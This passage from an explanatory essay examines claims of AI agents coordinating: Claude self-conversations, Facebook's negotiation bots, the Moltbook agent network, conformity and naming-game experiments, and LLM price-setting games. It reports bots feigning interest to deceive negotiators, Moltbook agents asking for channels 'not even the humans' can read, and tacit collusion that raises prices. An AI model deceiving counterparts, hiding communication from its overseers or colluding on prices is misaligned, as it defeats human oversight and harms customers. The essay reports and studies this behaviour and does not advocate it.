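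A feedback loop would explain much of the drift without any plan. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the last (an invented figure), the conversation would be about twice as effusive after seven replies and about 17 times as effusive after thirty. The timing of the drift fits this explanation. When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation whenever they liked, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other warmly, but they typically had not reached the spiritual stage. The strangest passages therefore came from instances that had no task and could not end the conversation.

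The presence of a second Claude and the lack of a task can't fully explain this behaviour, though. In automated safety tests where the model had a task or role, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. One began with Claude listing "darknet nodes" for an auditor that was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and ended in Buddhist-style verse.

A feedback loop also needs something to amplify, and there are competing explanations for what that was. Anthropic did not train the model for this behaviour on purpose, but it may have done so by accident, since two agents trained to be warm, curious and agreeable will tend to agree warmly about whatever interests them. The model may also have been imitating how AIs talk to each other in fiction. Or the words may reflect some kind of experience. Claude itself tended to interpret the transcripts this way when researchers showed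 them to it, on the assumption that it has experiences.

Claude's statements about itself are weak evidence for that last view. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that interviewed the model, found that small changes in the prompt could make it either insist that it was a person or dismiss the idea. Anthropic was not confident that such self-reports reveal anything about the model's welfare.

Results from later models suggest that the spiritual talk comes from training. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises a version of the experiment with 200 conversations for each of several Claude models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 most often talked about the conversation itself, at about 50%. If contact between AIs were enough to produce spiritual talk, the most common topic should not vary so much between models. These results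 don't show which part of training is responsible.

### How a technical effect becomes a story about intent

All three reports started from a real event, and the context they left out was publicly available. Lewis and colleagues explained the drift from English in a couple of sentences of a technical paper, where few reporters would look. GibberLink's code was public, but the short video didn't show the prompts. The Claude system card was public too, but people retelling it tended to leave out that the conversations had no task and that the models had no way to end the longest ones.

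Without that context, the behaviour can seem to have a motive. People may assume that bots that stop using English are hiding something, or that bots that chirp at each other don't want to be overheard. The Claude conversations drew a more benign interpretation, that the machines had become religious. Batra told Kahn that people keep ascribing intentions to things that have "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations", and that this reveals more about people than about bots.

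The stories may have helped produce later examples. Language models now learn from text that includes the 2017 coverage, and Batra suspects that agents on Moltbook that asked for private channels in 2026 were partly repeating what people had written about his experiment.

### What the debunkings left open

Debunking these reports removes the evidence they seemed to provide, but it doesn't make secret coordination less likely than it was before they appeared. None of the rebuttals was based on a search for such coordination.

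Some rebuttals also overstated their case. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) incorrectly said that the researchers had deliberately programmed the bots to experiment with language. It also said that Facebook had stopped them for being "too dumb". Yet the best agents averaged 4.6 points against 4.2 for the people they bargained with, even though they closed a deal only 57% of the time. They had also learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could "compromise" later by giving it up. They did this in readable English, so restricting agents to a language people understand does not prevent deception.

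Lewis accepted that the bots whose language had drifted had, in some sense, "a simple language". Other laboratories were deliberately getting bots to invent codes at the time. Nextgov describes an experiment in which two bots worked out their own signals for colours and shapes without human supervision. Kahn thinks agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning and made to cooperate would quite likely develop private ways of communicating that people would struggle to monitor. GibberLink's developers chose a public code and displayed the text on screen, but the same tool could have started an encrypted one instead.

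Lewis also told Snopes that AI systems "are always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people". That is limited reassurance, because the bots in his own experiment were pursuing the goal they had been given when they stopped speaking English, a change the researchers had neither asked for nor wanted.

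## Moltbook, the social network for AI agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and let tens of thousands of agents, belonging to thousands of strangers, read and answer one another's posts. The chatbots in the viral reports of 2017 to 2025 had talked in pairs, and their developers could explain their instructions. Anyone could read the posts on Moltbook, but outsiders could not see the agents' prompts, so much of the argument about the site was guesswork about what those prompts contained.

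### How agents joined and posted

Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. It runs on the owner's computer, where it can open files and use messaging apps such as Signal. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, had earlier called it Clawdbot and then Moltbot, which is where the site's name and its many lobster jokes come from. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built Moltbook with his own agent as a place where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind", according to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026).

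An owner directed an agent to join Moltbook. According to Okta's *Agents run amok*, the site then issued an API key, a kind of password for software, that let the agent start posting. Two text files shaped what it did next. SOUL.md held the agent's personality, while SKILL.md, which came from Moltbook, contained an instruction to leave at least four hours between visits and a list of suggested subjects, such as "share something you helped your human with today". At each visit, or "heartbeat", the agent read some posts, decided whether to write anything and went dormant until the next one.

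SKILL.md therefore gave the agents a common prompt. Ning Li, who studied the site's first two weeks, found phrases such as "my human" in 17.2% of the early posts. SKILL.md used the phrase "your human", so agents could have adopted the wording from the file rather than from one another's posts.

### What the registration figures counted

More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and by 5 February the site reported over 1.6 million. But accounts took almost no effort to create. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million. If the site's total included Nagli's test accounts, they made up more than 60% of it. Without them, the widely quoted average of 88 agents per human owner would fall to about 30.

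Far fewer agents took part than had registered. Li collected every public post up to 10 February, along with about 12% of the comments, and found contributions from 55,932 agents, about 3.5% of the number registered. Only 9,838 agents had posted five times or more.

### Religion, private channels and hostility to humans

On 29 January an agent announced that the "Church of Molt" was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. The religion, Crustafarianism, soon had five tenets and a scripture to which other agents added verses. The first agent's owner said the agent had designed the faith, built a website and welcomed converts while he was asleep.

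Other posts called for private channels. In one of the most widely shared, the agent Eudaemon_0 asked for encrypted spaces where "not even the humans" could read what agents wrote to each other. After the post spread, the agent wrote that its owner could read all its messages and that the encryption was meant to keep out third parties. *Welcome to Moltbook*, a round-up of posts and reactions, reproduces this milder explanation. It is hard to reconcile with the wording of the original post, though it fits the fact that the owner had made the messaging app the agent was promoting. A different agent proposed a language for agents only. Its owner said that he had not prompted the idea, and the agent insisted that its only aim was efficiency.

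Manifestos declaring humanity obsolete were rare on Moltbook, though they drew a lot of attention elsewhere. By Li's count, hostility to humans appeared in 0.43% of posts in the first days and 0.06% later. These figures may be too high, because the search terms included "humans are", which also occurs in harmless sentences.

### How people reacted

Elon Musk spoke of the "very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was also excited. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* quotes a post in which he called the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". "Takeoff" means a period in which AI abilities climb very quickly. Karpathy was struck that the agents were "self-organizing" and discussing how to speak privately.

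He soon qualified this. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him calling the site "a dumpster fire" and advising people not to run such agents on their computers. He said he had tried the system only on an isolated machine and "even then I was scared". Huamani described him as backtracking, but he did so only partly. In a longer post he allowed that he might be "overhyping" what the site showed at the time, but added, "I am not overhyping large networks of autonomous LLM agents in principle". He was confident that a computer security "nightmare" was coming, but didn't know whether to expect a coordinated "skynet", the hostile AI of the Terminator films.

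Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, also focused mostly on what might come next. In *Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026), he called Moltbook a "wright brothers demo", an early and clumsy version of something important. He described such sites as a shared scratchpad and asked how agents might use one to influence newcomers and "unlock large-scale coordination between agents". He did not report that this was happening.

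Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, was less surprised. He told Huamani that models learn from Reddit and from science fiction about AI, so an agent sent to Moltbook will write something that "looks very much like a Reddit comment with AI tropes". Harlan Stewart, whose tracing of fake screenshots did much to weaken the story, thought the site probably mixed human writing, AI writing and AI writing on topics people had chosen. He also warned against dismissing the whole subject, because agents that carry out tasks by themselves are "not science fiction".

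### Who wrote the posts

People could post on Moltbook without an agent, because the site accepted text sent with a simple web request. Wiz found no mechanism to check whether an AI was involved.

The exposed database also let outsiders control other people's agents. Moltbook's web page contained a key to the database, and the site lacked the access rules that normally make such a key safe to publish. With this key, Wiz could read 4,060 private conversations and the API keys of 1.5 million agents. Wiz could also rewrite existing posts, and did so once as a test after Moltbook had stopped outsiders from reading the agents' keys. Moltbook closed the last gap early on 1 February. Wiz's findings do not show how many outsiders used this access.

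According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, many of the most popular posts about the site on X turned out to be fake. One purported to show an agent publishing its owner's credit card details. Several about agents wanting to talk privately appear to have been ads for commercial services.

Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* points out, however, that comments were arriving too fast for people to have typed them all. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also asked his own agent to take part, and its comments were much like the others. Agents evidently did not need a script to write in this style, although his trial could not show which of the famous posts were scripted.

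Many posts probably fell somewhere in between. When Alexander looked for owners who had revealed their prompts, he found only a handful, and most of the prompts amounted to "go viral" or "be crazy". An agent with a prompt like that chooses its own theme, though its owner has asked it for drama.

Records from outside the site can help verify a post, but they don't always settle the matter. An agent called Emma described an experience that seemed to predate OpenClaw, and other agents doubted it. Emma cited a Reddit comment by its owner, which Alexander found. The comment was eight months old and gave the assistant's name as Emma, so the story wasn't made up for Moltbook. But it's unclear how the agent could have remembered the experience, and the owner may have suggested the post.

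A person probably orchestrated the clearest coordination on Moltbook. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. That was 32% of the comments Li collected up to that day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person was running all four accounts with a script. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which is some evidence against a single operator, but a script with many templates could produce that variety.

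### Ning Li's timing test

Li tried to separate human prompting from autonomous posting without seeing any prompts. The method relies on the heartbeat. An agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who steps in to make it post will disturb the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ mean interval

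Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a mean of 4 hours and a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. Intervals of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same mean but a CoV of about 1.16. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced and the rest as ambiguous. Li excluded comments because agents could reply at once when someone mentioned them.

The test required at least five posts per agent, so it covered only 18% of the agents in the sample. It classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. These shares depend heavily on the procedure. Li's version dated five days earlier, which covered a shorter period and accepted accounts with three posts, classified 26.5% as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced.

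An agent can have a high CoV without any human involvement. Moltbook went offline for about two days after the security breach, and Li describes removing only intervals shorter than a second, so the shutdown would count as one very long interval. An agent that posted exactly every four hours except for a 48-hour gap, with 11 posts before the gap and 11 after it, would have a CoV of about 1.5, and Li's thresholds would classify it as human-influenced.

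Agents could also choose not to post at some heartbeats. If an agent posts at each heartbeat with probability p, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its heartbeats has a CoV of about 0.7, which is ambiguous. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to be classified as autonomous.

Regular timing doesn't rule out human involvement either. Accounts in the autonomous group posted a median of 11.3 times a day, although a four-hour heartbeat allows only six visits a day. Some agents may have posted more than once per visit, but a person's script running on a timer would look just as regular. The test also measures only when an agent posts, not who chose the words. An owner who types "post something now" makes the timing less regular even if the agent writes every word.

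Li mainly checked the method using the shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm that human-operated agents came back first. But any account that had also posted before the shutdown had a long gap in its record, which would raise its CoV whoever ran it. The 36.9% is also close to the human-influenced share in the earlier version and well below the 54.8% in the later one.

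Li's paper is also inconsistent about the shutdown in other ways. One passage says the heartbeat-driven agents returned before the human operators. The paper says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the dates in its methods section are about 68 hours apart. Other signs of human involvement did not support the timing test. The earlier version reported that irregular posting was associated with promotional language and with owners who had throwaway Twitter accounts, but neither association was significant in the larger sample.

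Li also looked for the origins of six viral themes. For each one, Li searched for keywords, took the earliest match and examined the timing of its author's posts. Li then compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown, reasoning that themes that depended on human effort would fade.

| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall in share of posts after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
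| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Too few posts to classify | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Only four of the six accounts that started themes had posted enough to classify. Only 15.3% of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous, so four chosen at random would include no autonomous accounts about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

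The declines are also hard to interpret. "My human" became almost four times rarer, which Li attributes to an interruption in the site's own suggestions. Any of the themes may also have faded because the novelty wore off. Li classified hostility to humans as "mixed" in the earlier version, and as "probably human" only after adding a rule that a theme qualified for that label if its share had more than halved.

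The earliest post to match a keyword may not be the source of a viral theme. For consciousness, the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered it too sophisticated for an agent to have written without human help, but language models write such essays easily.

The study supports the modest conclusion that irregular posting was common and that none of the famous themes has been shown to originate autonomously. The traced screenshots and known fakes are better evidence for the claim that people staged particular posts.

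### Whether the agents influenced one another

Even if people started many of the themes, agents could have influenced each other afterwards, but most measurements suggest that their ties were weak. In Li's map of who commented on whose posts, 22,620 agents had 68,207 links from commenter to poster, and the poster returned only 1.09% of them, compared with the usual 20–30% in human social networks. When an agent first commented on another's post, it was usually responding to a new post in its feed (85.9% of cases) and rarely to a mention (0.8%). Almost 94% of comments answered the original post rather than another comment. The agents conversed little, but a post can influence an agent that doesn't comment on it.

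Li also tried to measure how quickly a human's influence fades along a chain of replies. In threads started by human-influenced accounts, opening posts averaged 119 words and replies two levels down averaged 16. For autonomous accounts, the averages were 67 and 38. Li interprets the steeper drop as agents "forgetting" the human contribution. However, length is a poor measure of influence because a very short reply can fully endorse a long post, and only 267 threads reached two levels of replies.

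A separate team, Li and colleagues, found that votes and comments had almost no effect on what agents wrote later. Across the site as a whole, they found that content soon settled into a stable pattern, though individual posts remained diverse. No agent stayed influential for long, and the agents established no common points of reference. If the agents had been developing a shared plan in public, it would probably have produced some lasting leaders or ideas.

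*The Moltbook Files* (2026), which presents a dataset of the site's content, summarises contrary findings that agents shifted towards the kinds of posts that drew upvotes. This could be compatible with the null result on votes if successful agents posted more, which would change the mix of posts on the site without any individual agent changing its behaviour. The same summary mentions "coordinated swarm behavior" together with the theft of API keys. One person could run hundreds of accounts on the site, so a single human might have organised such a swarm.

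The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in *Welcome to Moltbook*, wrote that the emerging superintelligence "isn't a machine, as widely predicted, but a network", and compared it to the way humans became more capable by connecting with one another. Moltbook offers little support for this. In an early analysis cited by Li, Lin and colleagues found that about a third of all messages were duplicates of viral templates and more than 93% of comments received no reply, so the agents were not pooling much knowledge.

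### Real causes and real effects

Alexander's proposal to look for causes and effects outside the conversation applies to single posts. His example, in Astral Codex Ten's second post about Moltbook, is an agent that complains that it hates its work on a cryptocurrency site. The complaint has a real cause if the agent has that job and complains more when the work goes badly. It has a real effect if the agent is more likely to avoid cryptocurrency when offered a choice of projects the next day.

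A post by Eudaemon_0 seems to show one agent influencing another. The post applied the Islamic distinction between *ikhlas*, or sincerity, and *riya*, or doing good for show, to the behaviour of agents. The idea appears to have come from AI-Noon, an agent whose owner used it for reminders of prayer times. AI-Noon had been commenting on the site from the standpoint of Islamic philosophy, and Eudaemon_0 wrote that the two had discussed *ikhlas* in private. As far as Alexander could tell, no other agent had adopted an idea in this way, so a shared model or prompt is an unlikely explanation.

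The evidence for a real effect is more limited. Eudaemon_0 began bringing up *ikhlas* everywhere, and Alexander guesses that its owner's messaging app kept AI-Noon's messages permanently in Eudaemon_0's prompt. If he is right, one agent had a lasting influence on another through a channel a person had built. But there's no sign that Eudaemon_0 did its ordinary work any differently, or that AI-Noon adjusted to Eudaemon_0 in return. The case is therefore evidence of influence but not of a joint plan.

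At least one post led to more than talk. An agent offered others a dollar in cryptocurrency to review its owner's product, and at least one seems to have done the review and collected the money.

Alexander's verdict was "not too real yet". Agents founded religions and political movements, but most projects attracted no one except their founder, and a few others got one or two promises of help that came to nothing. He attributed this to limits on how long a task agents could complete. Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind many of them, could complete programming tasks that take a person about four hours, but only half the time. He expected agent networks to become more "real" as agents became able to complete longer tasks.

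Alexander's findings also bear on Musk's remark about the singularity. Agents often complained about losing their memories, and some proposed technical fixes. Alexander wrote that if they built a memory system that other agents could use, it would be a profound example of a real effect. It would also have been a small case of AI improving AI. But everything he saw agents build appeared to have had human help, and much of it imitated other websites.

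### The sale to Meta

The two versions of the study together show about 135,000 posts on Moltbook in the five days after 5 February, more than in all the days before. These figures conflict with Li's statement that Moltbook had largely wound down by 6 February.

On 10 March 2026, Meta said it had agreed to buy the site, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Neowin's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the social media platform for AI agents* reported that the deal was due to close by the end of the month and that Schlicht and his business partner, Ben Parr, would join Meta Superintelligence Labs on 16 March. Meta did not disclose the price. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) singled out the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory". Meta was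 interested in helping agents find one another so that they could work for people and businesses, which is orchestrated coordination.

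## Experiments in which agents converge without being told to

The agents' prompts on Moltbook were hidden, which made it hard to tell whether agents were influencing each other or following shared instructions. In a laboratory experiment, the researchers write the prompts and control what each agent sees.

### A thousand agents and two letters

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested whether groups of agents would settle on one of two meaningless options. The researchers used ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, none newer than June 2024, and ran each group on a single model.

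*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which each group of agents began evenly split between two opinions. A program picked an agent at random and showed it a list of all the others, with a random name and a current opinion for each. The prompt called them "all your friends" and asked which opinion the agent wanted to support. It offered no reward and did not mention reaching agreement. The program recorded the answer and repeated this with another agent until everyone agreed or time ran out. Agents had no memory of earlier turns. In groups of 50, with about ten turns per agent, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

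The two opinions were labeled with the letters k and z. When the researchers tried "yes" and "no", the models were strongly biased towards "yes", so a group could have agreed without any agent using the list. The models might also slightly favor one letter, so the program kept swapping at random which letter stood for which opinion. A shared bias towards k would then push agents towards both opinions equally. The agreement therefore had to come through the list, which is good evidence that the agents influenced one another.

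### The majority force

Let m be the lead of one opinion over the other, as a share of the group. A 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. The probability that an agent picks the leading opinion was close to

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, and β is what the researchers call the majority force. An agent with β = 0 ignores the list and picks at random. With β = 0.5, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the majority 55% of the time. That is less than the majority's current 60%, so the lead tends to shrink. With β = 2 the agent joins it 69% of the time and the lead tends to grow. The dividing line is β = 1. Above it, a lead that arises by chance from an even split will usually build up into a large majority.

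Physicists use the same formula for an idealised magnet, the Curie–Weiss model, in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of all the others. Heat disturbs the alignment, so a group with a low β behaves like a magnet too hot to stay magnetised. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that every model tested "obeys the same mathematical law". But in the preprint, two of five reworded prompts gave a quite different curve for Llama 3 70B, and one did so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

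A group can have a stable majority without being unanimous. At β = 2, about 2% of agents will disagree with the majority at any moment. In a group of 30 that is less than one agent on average, so everyone soon agrees by chance. In a group of 1,000 it is about 20 agents, and the expected wait for all of them to agree with the majority at the same moment is impractically long. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia calculate that full agreement requires a β of roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but in most models the force weakened as the list got longer.

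The size at which these two trends cross is the largest group that can realistically agree. Öz reports this as around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest group tested. Models that did better on standard tests of ability could generally reach agreement in larger groups.

AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release from the University of Konstanz, compares these figures with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people someone can supposedly maintain relationships with without rigid rules. The comparison is loose because keeping up 150 relationships is a different task from picking a letter after seeing everyone else's choice.

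The reason large groups fail is disputed. Models may just misread long lists, so the researchers tested this by asking them to name the most frequent letter in a sequence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hardly followed majorities, was right 80% of the time on nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers concluded that the effect came from the social wording of the prompt and not only from poor counting.

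Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, found that the force stopped weakening in GPT-4o when the prompt included a tally of the two opinions, so the model didn't have to count them from the list. The two results are compatible if a model can find the majority when asked to, but doesn't reliably do so when asked which opinion it wants to support. The much newer Claude Opus 4.8 identified the majority without error at every group size Itkin tried, so the ceiling on group size may have been a weakness of older models. Itkin's estimates of that ceiling are not comparable with the published ones, partly because they use a lower threshold, β = 1.

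### The naming game

In the 1,000-agent study, every agent could see the whole group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli asked whether a group can agree when each agent sees only its own past encounters (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025).

Their naming game usually had 24 agents. At each step, a program paired two at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five encounters, but described the game as having a single partner and didn't reveal that there was a population. The agents were told that matching their partner earned points, but not to agree as a group.

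The agents converged without being told to. With three of the four models tested, nearly every pair of agents was matching by about the fifteenth population round, a unit of time that scales with the number of agents. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, in a similar number of population rounds.

In the study's measurements for Llama 3.1 70B, with only the letters Q and M to choose from, an agent nearly always switched to its partner's letter after a failure and nearly always repeated its own after a success. Suppose A plays Q against B's M, while C and D both play M. A and B lose 50 points each, and C and D gain 100 each. When A next meets C, both will probably play M and match. When B meets D, B will probably switch to Q while D stays with M, and they will fail to match.

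| Agent | First encounter (own letter, partner's) | Second encounter | Score | Chance of playing M next | Same history with Q and M swapped: chance of playing Q next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Q, M | M, M | +50 | 100% | 99.6% |
| B | M, Q | Q, M | −100 | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| C | M, M | M, M | +200 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| D | M, M | M, Q | +50 | 15.9% | 6.4% |

M is now ahead, but not securely. B is likely to switch to M, while D, after a single failure, is likely to switch away from it. On average, the four agents have a 75% chance of playing M in their next encounter.

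The last column shows where a group's preference for one letter can come from. Swapping the letters throughout lowers the average to about 63%, whereas it would change nothing if the model treated the letters alike. The drop occurs mainly because an agent with B's history of two failures is much more likely to settle on M than on Q. Yet agents with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from an even choice. They use the term "collective bias" for a group favouring a letter when its members, tested alone, show no preference.

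Groups can reverse a preference that agents show individually. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that single agents running on a Llama model preferred the word "straight" to "gay", while populations of six or more tended towards "gay". It also reports that the winning word became more predictable as populations grew, until the same word won every time.

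Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always played the other letter. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established. Human groups in similar experiments switch at around 25%. The 2% figure is about one agent in a population of 48, but it applied to a convention that the model already tended to abandon. Llama 3.1 populations gave up their weaker letter even with no dissenters added. The low figures therefore reflect the instability of some conventions more than the power of a determined minority.

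### Whether the models already know the game

Language models were probably trained on the many published papers about games like this one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may only be reproducing player behaviour described in their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful move as the best strategy. Fewer could predict the outcome for the group.

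Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. The textbook advice for two players, to stay with the first letter that works, would prevent agreement in a population because different pairs start with different letters. An agent reciting a script for agreement also would not abandon a successful convention when a few newcomers played something else.

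The reply addresses the idea that the agents were reproducing a known outcome, but it doesn't show where they got the habit of repeating successes and copying partners after failures. That habit may well have come from training data. Even so, an agent still has to see what its partner played before it can copy it. The training-data objection therefore weakens the claim that agents invent conventions much as people do, but leaves the evidence that they influence each other largely intact.

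In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested the objection by changing familiar games so that the well-known response was no longer the best one. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejecting normally leaves both with nothing, but people still tend to reject offers below about a third. In Bin Tareaf's version, a player who rejected an offer got 40 points, so accepting less was a mistake. Only one of 12 models had the correct cutoff. Another, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which suggests that it was applying the human cutoff from memory.

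In Bin Tareaf's naming game, every agent at first saw the ten names in the same order, and ten of the twelve models formed conventions. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own order and retested eight models. Seven still converged every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and the eighth failed in one run out of three. Much of the original speed had come from the agents' shared preferences rather than from negotiation. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list for every agent from the start, so their result doesn't have this problem. But shuffling doesn't remove every shared preference. When they offered the whole alphabet, their populations always settled on A, the letter that agents also overwhelmingly chose on their own.

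### Agreement without contact

Shared preferences alone can lead agents to make the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, running on the same model, that came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work within a shared code project, called "mvp-game-loop". If the model picks that name 60% of the time when working alone, we would expect 18 of 30 agents to choose it without any contact.

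These agents shared a forum, so some copying is possible. A writing workshop provides cleaner evidence. In more than one run, agents given no guidance on subject matter titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in separate runs presumably could not copy one another, so by the independence test these matches are not a sign of influence.

Identical choices can even be a sign that agents are not coordinating. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own source code. The agents had a communication channel but didn't use it to divide up the possibilities or warn each other of problems, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In another experiment, agents sharing a system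 with limited capacity all tried to get their jobs in by checking it up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

Repeating an experiment helps show whether agents agree because they share a disposition or because they follow one another. A shared disposition should produce the same answer in run after run, while following one another should lead different groups to settle on different answers. The naming game falls in between, since every run ends in agreement and the winning letter varies, but some letters win more often than others. Repetition is less useful for very large populations, where interaction can also lead to the same winner every time.

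### What following the majority leaves out

Group-wide agreement needs very little from each agent. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 naming games in which each of 16 agents could meet only three fixed neighbours. The simple rule of playing whatever recent partners had played most often predicted the agents' choices well. An agent can follow this rule without knowing anything about the wider group. But in networks made up of tight clusters with few links between them, the agents tended to remain split between several competing letters.

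None of these experiments gave agents a common goal. In the naming game, each agent's stated aim was to maximise its own points, and in the 1,000-agent study the agents had nothing to gain. The agents in that study also had no memory, so they could not have carried a plan from one turn to the next. They did adjust to one another, which is coordination in the most basic sense, but De Marzo told Dolan that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". The agents also did not defy anyone, since they gave a letter when the researchers asked for one.

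A follow-up comes closer to showing agents drawn away from what people want. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with 100 pairs of real positions, so each model had its own leanings. Their formula adds a model's leaning to the majority's lead, and the two can pull in opposite directions. When groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly split, they always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 45 of the 50 started with "biological sex classification", virtually every group stayed with it. The researchers estimate that groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the pairs with that model and on about 30% with ChatGPT.

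"Misalignment" here means that a group holds a position contrary to its usual leaning, which may or may not be harmful. De Marzo and colleagues also created the opposing majority themselves. In groups that had already settled, they did this by adding agents that never changed position, and in some cases the group kept its new position after these agents left. They describe the number of agents needed as small, but their main example added 35 to a group of 50. On renewable energy, where the model's leaning was much stronger, even 225 had no lasting effect.

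## Experiments in which agents fix prices

Pricing experiments can test for collusion as well as for coordination in the basic sense, because customers pay more when sellers settle on a high price, whereas nobody outside the naming game lost anything when its agents settled on a letter. Researchers can also use economic theory to predict what sellers would charge if they competed and what they would charge if a single owner controlled them all, then measure where the agents' prices fall between the two.

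### The Bertrand game

In a Bertrand game, each seller sets a price, customers respond, and each seller collects its profit. If the goods are identical and cost every seller the same, competition pushes the price down to cost, because anyone charging more invites a rival to charge a cent less. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a gentler version with two sellers, in which customers differ in which product they prefer and a small price gap doesn't move everyone. Each unit costs the seller 1, and a seller's sales in each round are

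sales = 100 × w ÷ (w + w′ + 1), where w = e^(4 × (2 − price))

Here w measures how attractive the seller's product is at its price, w′ measures the same for the rival's product, and the 1 represents the option of buying neither. Profit is the price minus 1, multiplied by sales.

| Prices | Profit of seller A | Profit of seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
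| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

The competitive price is 1.47, where neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price of 1.92 maximizes their combined profit, but a seller can earn more for one round by dropping to 1.66 and taking some of the other's customers.

Repetition can remove the temptation to cut prices. Suppose that after any price cut both sellers go back to 1.47 for good. The seller that cut its price gains about 7.2 once and then loses about 11.5 in every later round. The cut is profitable only if the seller values the next round's profit at less than about 39% of this round's. The folk theorem generalizes this result: sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* treats the theorem as the theoretical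 basis for collusion between AI agents. Sellers who sustain such an outcome just by watching each other's prices are colluding tacitly, which is still a form of coordination.

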